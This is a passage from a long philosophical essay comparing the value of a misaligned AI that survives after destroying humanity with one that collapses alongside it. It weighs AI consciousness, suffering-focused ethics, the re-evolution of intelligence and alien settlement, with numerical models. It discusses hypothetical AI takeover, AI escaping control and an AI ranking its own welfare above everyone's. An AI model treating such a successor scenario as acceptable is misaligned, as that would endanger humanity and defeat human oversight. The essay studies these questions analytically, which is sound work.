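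This reason for doubt would be weaker for an AI that replaced humanity and survived, because running its own mines, power plants and robots would probably teach it a good deal about the world. VanRullen doesn't think grounding is enough for consciousness, but his main objection would no longer apply to an AI that had it.

He also considers the hypothesis, which he calls *conscious supremacy*, that some advanced abilities, such as general reasoning or monitoring one's own thoughts, require consciousness. If so, Bostrom's uninhabited society could never exist, because nothing unconscious would be clever enough to build it. An AI that outlived humanity would almost have to be conscious, whereas a crude weapons system that wrecked the world and then lost power might not be.

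### How little anyone knows

In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong write that we don't know what consciousness is, what it does, whether it comes in degrees, which beings have it or how to test for it. If they are right, nobody knows whether an AI could plan without being conscious. One person who shares Soares's outlook was nevertheless 90% sure that fewer than 1% of hundreds of randomly produced superintelligent AIs would be conscious. A critic answered that reasoning about such probabilities was like writing fan fiction, because no one has observed a superintelligence.

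Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, combine 13 perspectives on consciousness instead of choosing one. They ask experts how likely a system is to have each of 206 properties, such as an internal model of itself. They use the answers to calculate how far each perspective should raise or lower the probability that the system is conscious. They then average the results, giving more weight to the perspectives that experts find more plausible.

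For the language models of 2024, the evidence lowered the probability of consciousness from a starting point of one in six. It lowered the probability much further for ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, and strongly favored consciousness in chickens. Perspectives that focus on thinking gave AI higher probabilities than those that focus on biology. Shiller and colleagues urge caution about the exact figures. Their caution is justified, because Hoel (2026) reports in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* that the latest estimates of this kind range from 1% to 80% depending on the assumptions. Soares's 10% is within that range, but the range is too wide to give it much support.

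Hoel wants to settle in advance whether AI is conscious, by building systems that almost no theory could count as conscious. His extreme example is an enormous lookup table, which only matches each input to a stored answer and so has almost no internal processing that a theory could identify as conscious. He proposes redesigning real AI systems to be more like this. Yudkowsky and Soares also think companies should make their AIs less likely to be conscious if they can, mainly to avoid mistreating them.

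Hoel argues that this would also make AI safer. An AI that knew it was unconscious could help and protect what has "ultimate value", but it could never regard itself as having any, so it would have no moral reason to replace humanity. This may be true of an AI that acts on moral reasons, but an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could replace humanity without believing that it had any value itself. If it did, Hoel's design would have ensured that its civilization contained no consciousness.

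AIs that kill everyone may also be more or less likely to be conscious than AIs in general. VanRullen suggests that a conscious AI might be capable of empathy, and so less inclined to harm us. If half of all powerful AIs were conscious, and the conscious ones were half as likely to kill everyone, only a third of the AIs that did so would be conscious. But Hoel worries that an AI that believed it was conscious might decide that its own welfare outweighed everyone else's. In that case, the AIs that killed everyone would be more likely than other AIs to be conscious. There is no good evidence about which effect would be stronger.

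### MacAskill's "roughly zero-value" futures

Some work on the long-run future doesn't distinguish between the two outcomes. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) groups human extinction and misaligned AI takeover together as "roughly zero-value" futures. He expresses the expected value of the future as the product of *Surviving*, the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, and *Flourishing*, the expected value of the future if it does.

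MacAskill illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival, followed by a future that is 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would add 20% of 10%, which is 2% of the best feasible future. Making the surviving futures perfect would add 80% of 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. He concludes that improving good futures may matter about as much as preventing catastrophes.

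Mutual collapse and a persisting successor both count as zero in this calculation. Treating them as equal does little harm to MacAskill's argument. If half of the 20% risk came from an AI whose civilization would be worth 1% of the best feasible future, including that civilization would raise the expected value of the future only from 8% to 8.1%. But on MacAskill's numbers, the future that humans are likely to create is worth just 10% of the best one, so this AI civilization would be a tenth as good as ours, and its collapse would be a real loss by that standard.

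MacAskill notes that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future, as long as the systems converged on the right moral view and acted on it. He also separates takeover from extinction in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, another essay in the series. There he considers a skeptical argument against trying to improve the very long-run future except by preventing catastrophe, and says it doesn't justify working to prevent AI takeover either. This distinction makes sense if an AI takeover changes who controls the future, while extinction can leave nobody to control it.

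### A 10% chance that the AI is conscious

An AI civilization that is probably worthless can still have a high expected value. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI is conscious, and that if it is, its civilization will be half as good as a human future. Its expected value is then 0.1 × 0.5, or 5% of a human future. If that future would contain 10²³ lives, the AI's survival is worth as much as 5 × 10²¹ of them. On the total view, an AI that survives is therefore far better than one that collapses and leaves nobody behind.

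If some people survive the collapse, however, a 23% chance of recovery makes it more than four times as good as the surviving AI, which is worth 5%. Even if there were only a one in five chance that anyone survived, the collapse would be worth 4.6%, almost as much as the surviving AI.

Supporters of AI successors can reply that AIs might be more conscious than people, or produce more welfare per unit of energy. If a conscious AI civilization were worth five times as much as a human one, a 10% chance of it would be worth half a human future, and the AI's survival would be much better than its collapse. But the factor of five is a guess about AIs' experiences, which they may not have at all, and an opponent could just as reasonably guess a factor of one fifth.

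The chance that an AI is conscious is also higher than the chance that its life is good. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes *sentientism*, the view that an AI is a moral patient only if some of its experiences feel good or bad. On this view, an AI that saw colors but had no good or bad experiences would be conscious but would not matter morally. And some AIs that did have such experiences might have lives not worth living.

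### An unconscious AI that preserves human culture

Suppose the AI is certainly unconscious but preserves everything humans have made, and even has robots perform *Hamlet* each night to empty seats. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky writes that a universe with no one to witness it "might as well not be". If so, the performances are worth no more than the empty universe that would remain if the AI had collapsed too.

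In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore took the opposite view. He imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one beautiful and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful one exist. He later gave up the idea, but anyone who still finds it convincing can see some value in the AI's museum. They might see less value in new plays the AI wrote for itself. Hoel expects people to treat even excellent work by an unconscious AI as a substitute for the real thing, because part of what they value in a book is the person who wrote it.

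A better reason to value the museum is that somebody might eventually visit it. Aliens could find it, or the AI could use stored human DNA to bring people back. If the AI collapsed too, most of the records would be gone long before any visitor arrived. But the museum would be worth something only if the AI let visitors in, and an AI that had killed humanity might not.

An unconscious AI's archive of human culture also seems less valuable when compared with a small group of human survivors. A few thousand farmers who had forgotten Shakespeare but still sang to their children would have a living culture. On the view that only conscious lives matter, their songs would be worth more than a perfect archive that nobody ever enjoyed.

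### Views on which consciousness is not required

Everything so far assumes that a being must be conscious to matter. Preference utilitarians, as Barnett notes, needn't accept this, so they could find a great deal of value in an unconscious AI civilization. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda Draft 3* also lists Shelly Kagan and Peter Carruthers among those who base moral standing on certain kinds of desire or agency that may not depend on consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) mentions another possible basis, a stake in one's own continued existence. An AI with long-term plans might well have such a stake, and it would lose what it had at stake when the power failed.

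It is hard to say what counts as a preference. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, behaved as though it wanted to win. If that is enough, we could do a great deal of good by running many chess computers against weak opponents. Someone who holds a preference view would presumably require more, such as plans that extend over years and adapt when circumstances change. A surviving AI would probably meet that standard, but a weapons system watching for missiles would not.

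It is also unclear how to add up the preferences. A paperclip maximizer that controls a galaxy might have one preference, or one for each of its copies. If it counts as a single being, eight billion people had far more at stake than it did. If each copy counts separately, the AI could outweigh humanity just by duplicating itself, even though every copy wants the same thing.

A preference view also has to be a total view to make the survival of an AI civilization very valuable. If only satisfying existing preferences matters, there is no reason to regret that a collapse prevents trillions of later AIs from existing, because they never wanted anything. Only the preferences of the AI that did exist and the people it killed would then count. The AI may have wanted the universe to be full of paperclips long after its own hardware had worn out. But the people also had wishes about the distant future,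 and a theory that counts the AI's wishes has to count theirs, including many parents' wish that their descendants survive.

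## Views that prefer an empty world because it holds less suffering

A *suffering-focused view* holds that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. On many such views, it is terrible if humanity and the AI are both destroyed, but still better than if the AI survives, because a surviving AI could create vast numbers of suffering minds across space. Someone with this view would be relieved to learn that a surviving AI was unconscious, because then nobody in its civilization could suffer.

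Some suffering-focused views give happiness no weight. Others, which Simon Knutsson and Magnus Vinding call "weak negative" views, give it some. Suppose a civilization contains *k* times as much happiness as suffering, measured at the exchange rate most people would accept. Someone who gives suffering *w* times the usual weight should prefer that civilization to an empty universe only if *k* is greater than *w*. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) describes a hypothetical future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. If the two groups' feelings are equally strong, *k* is ten billion, and almost anyone who gives happiness some weight would prefer this future to an empty universe. Someone who gives happiness no weight would count only the 10²⁵ unhappy individuals and so prefer the empty universe.

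### Tomasik's argument from computing power

Brian Tomasik, who co-founded the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) that spreading through space would probably multiply suffering. Life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilization that harvested the rest could run far more computation, and total suffering would rise unless almost none of that computation involved suffering.

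Space colonization could cause suffering even if people stayed in control. They might carry wild animals to other planets, or simulate evolution or wars in such detail that the simulated creatures felt pain. They might also rely on *suffering subroutines*, parts of larger programs that learn through something like pain. Anyone who gives priority to preventing such suffering has a reason to prefer that neither humans nor AI colonize space.

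Tomasik thinks there is about a 70% chance that colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevented. In an early version of his essay, 70% was the chance that colonization would be "net bad". By his last update in 2019, he had kept the number but narrowed its meaning to the chance that colonization would increase total suffering, ignoring happiness. The other 30% covers futures in which people relieve more suffering than they cause, perhaps by helping creatures on other planets.

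The 70% figure therefore doesn't show that the future would be bad on balance. Tomasik has said that at the exchange rates most people use between happiness and suffering, expected happiness would exceed expected suffering by a factor of between 2 and 50. He considers those rates insane, because someone using them would accept a minute of medieval torture in return for a few days or weeks of good life. Someone who gave suffering 100 times the usual weight would prefer an empty universe even if the factor were 50. At ten times the usual weight, the range is too wide to tell which is better.

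### Benatar's asymmetry and Knutsson's empty world

The philosopher David Benatar reaches a similar ranking without relying on any forecast about space. He argues that pleasure and pain are asymmetric. For a person who exists, pain is bad and pleasure is good. If nobody exists, the absence of pain is good, even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure isn't bad, because nobody is deprived of it. He concludes that existence contains both good and bad, while non-existence has nothing bad about it.

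Benatar, as quoted by Mogensen, concludes that "it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people". He says the same of conscious life in general, which would include a conscious AI civilization. This makes him a pro-extinctionist. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) thinks that "surely just a few" theorists consider human extinction good.

Benatar's asymmetry implies that a life of bliss with a single pinprick in it would be better never begun, because the pinprick is bad. Many people find this absurd. By the same reasoning, a galaxy of blissful AIs who each felt one pinprick would be worse than a dead galaxy. Christian Piller (2022), in *Benatar's Anti-Natalism*, compares the doctrine to the insult of calling someone a waste of space. That comparison doesn't refute the doctrine, but the argument also has a gap. Even if adding a happy life doesn't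 make the world better, happy lives might still make up for unhappy ones in the same population. If so, a future containing both need not be worse than no future at all.

Knutsson reaches the same conclusion more directly. In *My moral view* (2023), he gives priority to reducing severe suffering and denies that anything has positive value. If he is right, no world can have a value above zero, which is the value of an empty world. He therefore calls an empty world the best possible one, but he would not call it good. Someone who would prefer the AI to collapse after destroying humanity can likewise deny that anything about the collapse is good.

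One can also prefer an empty world for less extreme reasons. Knutsson (2016) discusses several claims that differ in strength and in what they imply for an AI civilization.

| Claim | Who holds it | What it implies about a surviving AI civilization |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing can be better than an empty world | The philosopher Christoph Fehige | Even a perfectly happy one is no better than collapse |
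| No amount of good can make up for some kinds of suffering | The philosopher Ingemar Hedenius | It is worse than collapse if it contains any suffering of that kind |
| The future has a negative expected value | Knutsson | It is worse than collapse if terrible suffering is likely enough |

Knutsson holds the last claim partly because surviving humans might build an unstoppable AI that creates a horrible future. In his view, the possibility of a lasting AI successor could make human survival too risky.

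### Preferring the aftermath without wanting the event

Benatar distinguishes a *killing-extinction*, in which people die against their will, from a *dying-extinction*, in which they choose to stop having children. He accepts only the second. He even thinks people might be justified in having some children to make the decline more gradual, because the last generation could be very miserable. A mutual collapse in which billions starve over a winter is the kind of ending he wants to avoid.

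Almost everyone who thinks an empty world would be better also condemns killing to bring it about. Knutsson rejects violence outright. Tomasik wants people who fear space colonization to bargain with its supporters, offering not to oppose it in exchange for safeguards against suffering. Violence would also discredit the cause, and a disaster that fell short of extinction could leave a harsher civilization to colonize space later. These writers rank a world where the AI collapses after destroying humanity above one where it survives, but they would try to prevent both.

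Critics answer that this restraint doesn't follow from the theory. If the only duty is to minimize suffering, then anyone who could painlessly destroy the world ought to do it. Knutsson (2017) replies that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it implies that it would be right to painlessly kill everyone and replace them with slightly happier beings, such as conscious machines. A takeover by AIs with good lives would be close to this case. The reply doesn't vindicate either theory, but it shows that both face the problem because they judge acts only by their results. Someone who thinks the killing is wrong can still ask which aftermath is better.

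### Whether the future would be good on balance

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue for a more hopeful forecast in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They count both happiness and suffering. They assume that future agents will have powerful tools, and therefore that the value of the future depends mainly on what those agents want.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare what future agents would want with what we would want after long reflection. The two could be similar, unrelated or opposite. Agents who care about reflection would have more time and knowledge for it than we do, so their wishes would probably overlap with our reflected wishes. If their values drifted instead, they would be far more likely to want something unrelated than the exact opposite, because there are so many possible things to want. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect agents to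 put more resources into creating happy minds than miserable ones. A mind designed for bliss should also contain much more happiness per unit of energy than a robot worker contains pain, so even a small effort to create happy minds could outweigh a lot of accidental suffering.

A critique of the essay disputes both its values and its forecast. The total view implies that a world of perfectly happy people can be worse than one where a larger number live in pure agony, if enough others have lives barely worth living. The critique treats this as a reason to think that happiness can't always make up for suffering. Merely giving suffering extra weight doesn't avoid the problem, because adding enough barely good lives brings it back.

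The critique also argues that suffering is simpler to produce than value. If a good future needs many things at once, as Yudkowsky thinks, most futures will lack at least one of them. Pain doesn't require such a combination, so agents whose aims are unrelated to ours might create a good deal of suffering by accident but very little that is valuable.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that colonization looks bad on strongly suffering-focused views, so part of this dispute is about how plausible those views are. Their argument is fairly persuasive for someone who thinks happiness can make up for suffering and expects people to stay in charge. But it offers little reassurance about a misaligned AI, because they say that most of the expected future harm plausibly comes from indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI.

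They also consider the *option value* of survival, meaning that wiser descendants could decide not to colonize space if it would do harm. In their model, where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, this option is worth only 0.07, because only well-meaning agents would use it and they would probably have colonized space humanely anyway. A misaligned AI would have no reason to stop. If both humanity and the AI collapsed but some people survived, someone might still be able to choose not to colonize space.

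### Whether a misaligned AI would create suffering

An AI would rarely create suffering for its own sake. One that wants paperclips has no reason to value suffering in itself, and Tomasik thinks humans are more sadistic than most AIs would be. But an AI might still create suffering for strategic reasons, for example by threatening to torture minds that a rival cares about.

A near miss, in which an AI has almost the right goals, could be worse. For example, developers might want an AI to create vast numbers of happy simulated people, but the AI might save computing power by simulating them so badly that they go mad. Tomasik thinks the chance of such an outcome is close to zero for an AI with random goals, and highest for an AI that has nearly the right goals but has escaped human control. Barnett hopes that AIs trained on human writing will absorb human ideas of value, but if they absorb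 those ideas imperfectly, this training could make a near miss more likely.

Tomasik expects most of the suffering from a misaligned AI to be a by-product of its other activities. A surviving AI would need robots to run its mines and factories, and robots that learned to avoid damage might feel something like fear. It would also have reason to learn about the world, and Sotala and Gloor (2017) discuss the possibility that an AI would simulate conscious people to study their psychology and then destroy them, or simulate the history of life on Earth to estimate how common other civilizations are.

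Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that side effects on such minds would be random, so neither good nor bad on average. One reader objected that people are merely indifferent to chickens, yet breeding them for meat and eggs has left many in chronic pain. Brauner replied that minds used as tools might still have good lives overall, even in harsher conditions than their designers intended. That is possible, but chickens are one of the few real cases of an intelligent species reshaping other minds for its own use, and their pain is evidence against it.

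A surviving AI might cause very little suffering. Once its factories were running, simple machines could repeat the same steps forever without hunger or predators. An exact simulation of a planet would probably need a computer at least as big as the planet, so the AI might use cruder models that felt nothing. But Tomasik expects it to reserve at least a few planets' worth of computing power for science and strategy, which could hold far more minds than Earth does.

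In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik makes up numbers to compare a misaligned AI with one that serves human values. The units are arbitrary, and negative numbers mean more suffering.

| Source | Misaligned AI | AI serving human values |
|---|---|---|
| Robot workers and suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
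| Behavior that humans would consider crazy | −10 | none listed |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | none listed | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | none listed | −15 |
| Wild animals, real and simulated | none listed | −3.2 |
| Making the physical universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Undiscovered ways to reduce suffering | none listed | +50 |
| Sum | −210 | −228.2 |

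Tomasik says his analysis has "huge error bars", so the small difference between the sums means nothing. The largest difference between individual entries is the 100 units from simulations that people would run because they valued them, and he expects most of those simulations not to contain intense suffering. A human future would therefore contain much more happiness than an AI's and roughly as much suffering. Someone who counts only suffering has about as much reason to fear humanity's expansion as an AI's, while someone who also counts happiness has much more reason to fear the AI's, since it would still cause the accidental suffering but without most of the happiness.

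On these numbers, a mutual collapse that left nobody to colonize space would avoid all 210 units of suffering under the AI. If Soares is right that a misaligned AI has only about a 10% chance of leading to a future with much consciousness, the expected suffering falls to 21 units, which is still worse than none. The total could also be lower if the AI wanted to eliminate something, such as cancer, because it might then try to make the universe smaller. In that case, Tomasik would change the −100 to about +50, which reduces the total from 210 units of suffering to 60.

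### The animals left behind

A mutual collapse would probably not leave the Earth empty. For every human, there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. If complex life survived, wild animals could go on living and dying for perhaps another 500 million years.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it is very unclear whether wild animals' lives are good, but suspect that they are bad overall according to most views. Many small animals have huge numbers of young, most of which die painful deaths soon after birth. Evolution may also have made pain stronger than pleasure, because ignoring a predator is more likely to kill an animal than missing a meal.

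The answer depends heavily on how much animals with small brains count. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model of a future that resembles today's world, space colonization is good if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An ant has roughly 250,000 neurons and a human 86 billion, so one person counts as much as about 344,000 ants under the first method and fewer than 600 under the second.

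Many farm animals would starve in their sheds when the power failed, but factory farming would then end, at least until human survivors rebuilt it. The average life on a factory farm is probably not worth living, so a suffering-focused view would count the end of factory farming as a large improvement.

On a strict suffering-focused view, a mutual collapse is better than a surviving AI unless there is almost no chance that the AI would create suffering minds. A surviving AI might end the suffering of wild animals by covering the land with factories, so if it were certainly unconscious, its survival would be better than a collapse that left the forests full of animals. But we can't be certain of that, and the AI could have far more energy to use, since the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If it used all of the Sun's light, with a billionth as much suffering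 per unit of energy as the Earth's wildlife, it would create about twice as much suffering as the wildlife does.

Human survivors also complicate the ranking, because they could either reduce suffering or increase it. Humans are the only species known to have thought about helping wild animals, although many environmentalists would oppose interfering with nature. Survivors might also rebuild and colonize space. If a preindustrial remnant has a 23% chance of becoming interstellar, as in the model described earlier, Tomasik's 70% estimate implies about a 16% chance that its descendants would add to the universe's suffering. Even a one-in-a-million chance of spreading wildlife to a million Earth-sized planets would double the expected number of wild animals.

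On a strict suffering-focused view, a collapse that left only microbes could be better than one that left human farmers and forests, because there would be less suffering. Most people would find that ranking monstrous, which is a strong reason to give some weight to happiness, or to the survival of humanity itself.

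## Whether a new species or aliens could take humanity's place

If an AI kills everyone and then stops working, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or aliens might settle the stars that humans would have reached. An AI that survives would probably prevent this by occupying the Earth and the space around it. A world without people may therefore be worth more than zero if the AI collapses. How much more depends on how likely another civilization is to take humanity's place and how good it would be.

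Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect some living things to survive most of the disasters that could end humanity, but they list misaligned AI among the exceptions. This exception makes sense mainly for an AI that survives, since one that soon loses power would probably leave most other species alive. If some people live through the collapse, their recovery matters far more than any replacement, since recovery would take thousands of years rather than millions.

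### How long another intelligent species might take

One rough estimate gives a 0.05% chance that no intelligent species would ever evolve again if humanity died in a repeat of the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. That impact was 66 million years ago, so the estimate assumes that a new intelligent species takes an average of 66 million years to appear, and it assumes the same average gap between impacts of this size. Another impact is then as likely as not to come before the new species, so the estimate doubles the average wait to 132 million years.

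The wait for a new species follows an exponential distribution, so the species has the same chance of appearing in any year, however long the wait has already been. If the average wait is *m* and the Earth stays habitable for a time *T*, the chance that no species appears is *e*^(−*T*/*m*). With an average wait of 132 million years and a billion habitable years left, this is *e*^(−1000/132), or about 0.0005.

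The doubling is a mistake, although it makes the estimate more cautious. If the chance is the same every year, evolution never makes any progress that an asteroid could undo, so asteroids don't lengthen the wait. In reality, asteroids probably would lengthen it, because large brains take a long time to evolve and large animals tend to die first.

More seriously, the formula turns a guess about the average wait into near certainty. The same person also tried an average of 5.5 million years, roughly the time since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, and the chance that no species appears fell to about 1 in 10⁷⁹. Nobody can be that sure of anything about evolution, and the person who made the estimate accepted that the real chance must be higher because the model could be wrong.

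The other input is how long the Earth will stay habitable. The Sun is slowly getting brighter. In a warmer climate, rain weathers silicate rocks faster, which removes more carbon dioxide from the air, so plants might starve before they overheat. In 1982 James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that plants had only another 100 million years. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) uses a three-dimensional climate model and finds that simpler models exaggerate the warming. If weathering speeds up strongly with heat, plants such as corn run out of carbon dioxide in 1.35 billion years, but hardier ones could last about 1.8 billion. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) also finds that more than a billion years is very likely under a wide range of assumptions about seafloor weathering.

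Large animals may not last as long as plants. If weathering responds only weakly to heat, the average temperature passes 50 °C in about 1.7 billion years, and most big-brained animals would struggle to survive well before that. One critic of the 0.05% estimate expects the Earth to become uninhabitable for intelligent life in 100 to 500 million years. If a new intelligent species takes 132 million years to evolve on average, the chance that none evolves in time would be 47% with 100 million years left and 2% with 500 million.

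The table gives the chance that no new intelligent species evolves.

| Average wait | 600 million habitable years | 1 billion | 1.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 million years | 1% | 0.05% | 0.0001% |
| 1 billion years | 55% | 37% | 17% |
| 5 billion years | 89% | 82% | 70% |
| 50 billion years | 99% | 98% | 96% |

The new climate research suggests that a replacement species would have more time to evolve, but if the average wait for one is 5 billion years or more, even tripling the time available makes little difference.

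### Why one past case can't settle it

Human history is poor evidence about the average wait for intelligence to evolve, because anyone who asks lives on a planet where it already has. If the average wait were 5 billion years, only about 1% of planets like the Earth would produce an intelligent species within 66 million years of a giant impact. But everyone on those planets would look back on a quick recovery and might conclude that this is normal.

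The date of our arrival is some evidence about the average wait for a species like ours. If that wait were almost endless, a species that did evolve would be equally likely to do so at any point in the Earth's habitable time, so we would be rather lucky to have arrived in the first 66 million of 1,066 million years. Even given that some species did evolve, the date favors an average wait of 132 million years over an almost endless one by about five to one. But this counts from the asteroid, an arbitrary starting point. If we count from the first animals, about 600 million years ago, the same comparison favors the almost endless wait by about eight to one.

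In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used similar reasoning to argue that intelligence is rare. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's lifetime, although nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution with the life of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we would expect to be on a younger planet. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it late. Carter concluded that our evolution included one or more *hard steps*, each of which takes so long on average that it would usually not happen in the time available.

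With *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all within time *t* is roughly proportional to *tⁿ*. On planets where they all happen, the last comes on average *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the habitable period. The number of steps that best fits the Earth is therefore its habitable time so far divided by the habitable time left. The Earth has had surface water for about 4.4 billion years, so the best fit is about seven hard steps if 600 million years remain, but two or three if 1.8 billion remain. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) takes a longer future as a sign that intelligence may be easier to evolve than people thought, but notes that a single hard step could still be improbable enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

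If forests and mammals survived the collapse, most of the steps towards intelligent life would already be complete, so the chance of a new intelligent species would depend mainly on whether the last step was hard. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) compares eight published lists of possible hard steps, and all eight include the appearance of *Homo sapiens*. MacAskill has also warned that the step to human-like intelligence may be extremely unlikely. Only one species on Earth has ever built a radio, whereas eyes have evolved about 40 times. One theory is that human intelligence grew through sexual selection, like a peacock's tail, in which case it might have been an accident that evolution would not repeat.

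Mills and colleagues propose that there were no hard steps. On their account, humans arrived late because the Earth took billions of years to become suitable for them. A trait that looks unique may also have evolved several times in lineages that later died out. The first species to build cities would probably stop a second from doing the same, so we would see only one even if the step were easy. If Mills and colleagues are right, much of the slow change has already happened, because the air already has the oxygen that large animals need. Popular Science's *New theory ups the odds that intelligent aliens exist* concludes that another intelligent form of life could appear if we went extinct.

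They don't claim to have disproved the older model, though, and it still has defenders. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* argues that the older model offers the simplest explanation of why we see no aliens, which is that very few planets are lucky enough to produce intelligence. Evolution does sometimes repeat itself. A Big Think article on whether something like humans could evolve again gives the example of sea turtles, which have several times evolved the flat jaws they need to eat seagrass, though they were already turtles each time.

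The 0.05% estimate is far too confident, because nobody can rule out a very hard last step. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that this step is practically impossible, they should put the chance that no new species evolves at 20% or more, whatever the average wait would be otherwise. One participant in the debate guessed 20%, then lowered the figure after considering how quickly the first primates led to a civilization. That adjustment is reasonable, but it should be small, because it relies on the speed of the only success we know about.

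The wait also depends on which species survive. If the AI used a disease that killed only humans, chimpanzees could start from a good position, since they already use tools and live in complicated societies. But they catch many human diseases and are already endangered. One estimate puts the most likely wait near 100 million years, assuming primates would have to evolve again from something like a rodent. The prospects would be much worse if only microbes survived. The first animals appeared about 3 billion years after the first microbes, which is longer than the Earth will remain habitable. Animals might evolve faster the second time if enough oxygen remained.

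### Whether the newcomers would do better than humans

A new species would have to avoid destroying itself too. Tonn (2007), in *Futures Sustainability*, argues that human extinction is preferable on these grounds only if *q* × *s* is greater than *h*, where *h* is the chance that humans survive in the long run, *q* is the chance that a new intelligent species evolves after them, and *s* is the chance that this species then survives. Tonn thinks this shows that humans are the best bet for life on Earth.

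The inequality is hard to satisfy because the new species would have to be safer than humans, and *q* can't be more than 1. In the model of collapse and recovery described earlier, humanity has a 52% chance of becoming interstellar. If a new species has only a 50% chance of evolving, the Earth's prospects would be worse than they are now, even if that species were certain to survive.

But a mutual collapse could be worse than human survival and still be better than a persisting AI successor, as long as it is better than what the AI would build. If *q* is 50% and the newcomers have the same 23% chance of reaching the stars as preindustrial human survivors, the overall chance is about 12%. If their civilization would be as good as ours, the empty Earth is worth more than an AI future that is 5% as good as a human one, but less than one that is 25% as good, which is Christiano's figure.

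Even 23% could be too high, because a new species might build a civilization but never have the resources to leave the planet. A critic of quick re-evolution points out that the fossil fuels humans have burned built up over the whole history of complex life, and that phosphate spread thinly across the seabed may never become worth mining again.

A new species might also build an AI that kills it. If intelligence evolves easily, that is some evidence that it is easy to build, so where a new species appears soonest, it may also soon face the same danger. Such a takeover would produce the surviving AI that the first collapse prevented, a hundred million years later.

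One proposal is to leave records on the Moon, where they might last until a new species found them. Humans landed there long before they could build a dangerous AI, so a new species might find the records in time to learn from them. The proposal also includes human DNA, in the hope that the finders would bring people back. If the finders settled the galaxy and gave the humans one ten-thousandth of it, that would still be about ten million stars. A critic expected the revived humans to be few and controlled by whoever was studying them. The records seem more promising as a warning than as a way to bring humanity back.

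The delay itself would put little of the universe out of reach. Because the universe is expanding, a civilization that set out in 10 billion years could reach only 15% of the volume open to one that set out today. If that volume shrinks by a constant percentage each year, waiting 132 million years would lose 2 or 3% of it, and waiting a billion years would lose about 17%. The larger risk is that another civilization would reach that space first.

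### How much of the empty space aliens would fill

In 2019 the researcher Lukas Finnveden modeled how much of the universe aliens would settle if humans didn't. The model starts with a very wide range of guesses about how many Earth-like planets produce a civilization that spreads between galaxies. No such civilization has reached the Milky Way, which makes the highest guesses very unlikely. Finnveden then applies the *self-indication assumption*, which reasons from the fact that we exist and treats a possible world as more probable the more observers like us it contains. This makes the lowest guesses much less likely. The result is a fairly narrow range in which such civilizations are about as common as they could be without having already reached us.

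Finnveden next simulates these civilizations spreading at 80% of the speed of light, with each galaxy going to whoever arrives first. Travelers from Earth would find only about 5% of the reachable universe still unclaimed. If they never came, other civilizations would eventually settle about 70% of that 5%, and the remaining 30% would stay empty. (The detailed results give 64% and 36%. Other reasonable assumptions about travel and planets put the aliens' share between 50 and 80%.)

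One reader used these figures to compare extinction with an AI takeover. The comparison assigns a value of 1 to humans settling our 5% of the reachable universe. It assumes that aliens would use the same space just as well, and that a misaligned AI would take all of it and create nothing of value. If everyone dies and no AI survives, aliens recover 0.7 of the value, so the loss is 0.3. If the AI survives, the loss is 1. On these assumptions, preventing the AI takeover is about three times as important as preventing extinction without a successor. The other 95% belongs to aliens in both cases, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

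The calculation was about disasters like pandemics, but a mutual collapse with no human survivors has the same effect. In general, if aliens would fill a share *f* of the space and use it *v* times as well as humans, the collapse loses 1 − *fv* of the value of a human future. If the AI survives and its civilization is worth *a* times as much as a human one, the loss is 1 − *a*.

| Assumptions | Loss if the AI collapses | Loss if the AI survives | Ratio |
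|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens fill 70% and are as good as humans, AI worth nothing | 0.30 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Aliens fill only 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Aliens fill 80% | 0.20 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Aliens half as good as humans | 0.65 | 1 | 1.5 |
| AI a fifth as good as humans | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2.7 |
| Aliens half as good, AI a fifth as good | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| No aliens come, AI a fifth as good | 1 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
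| Aliens do as much harm as humans would do good, AI worth nothing | 1.70 | 1 | 0.6 |

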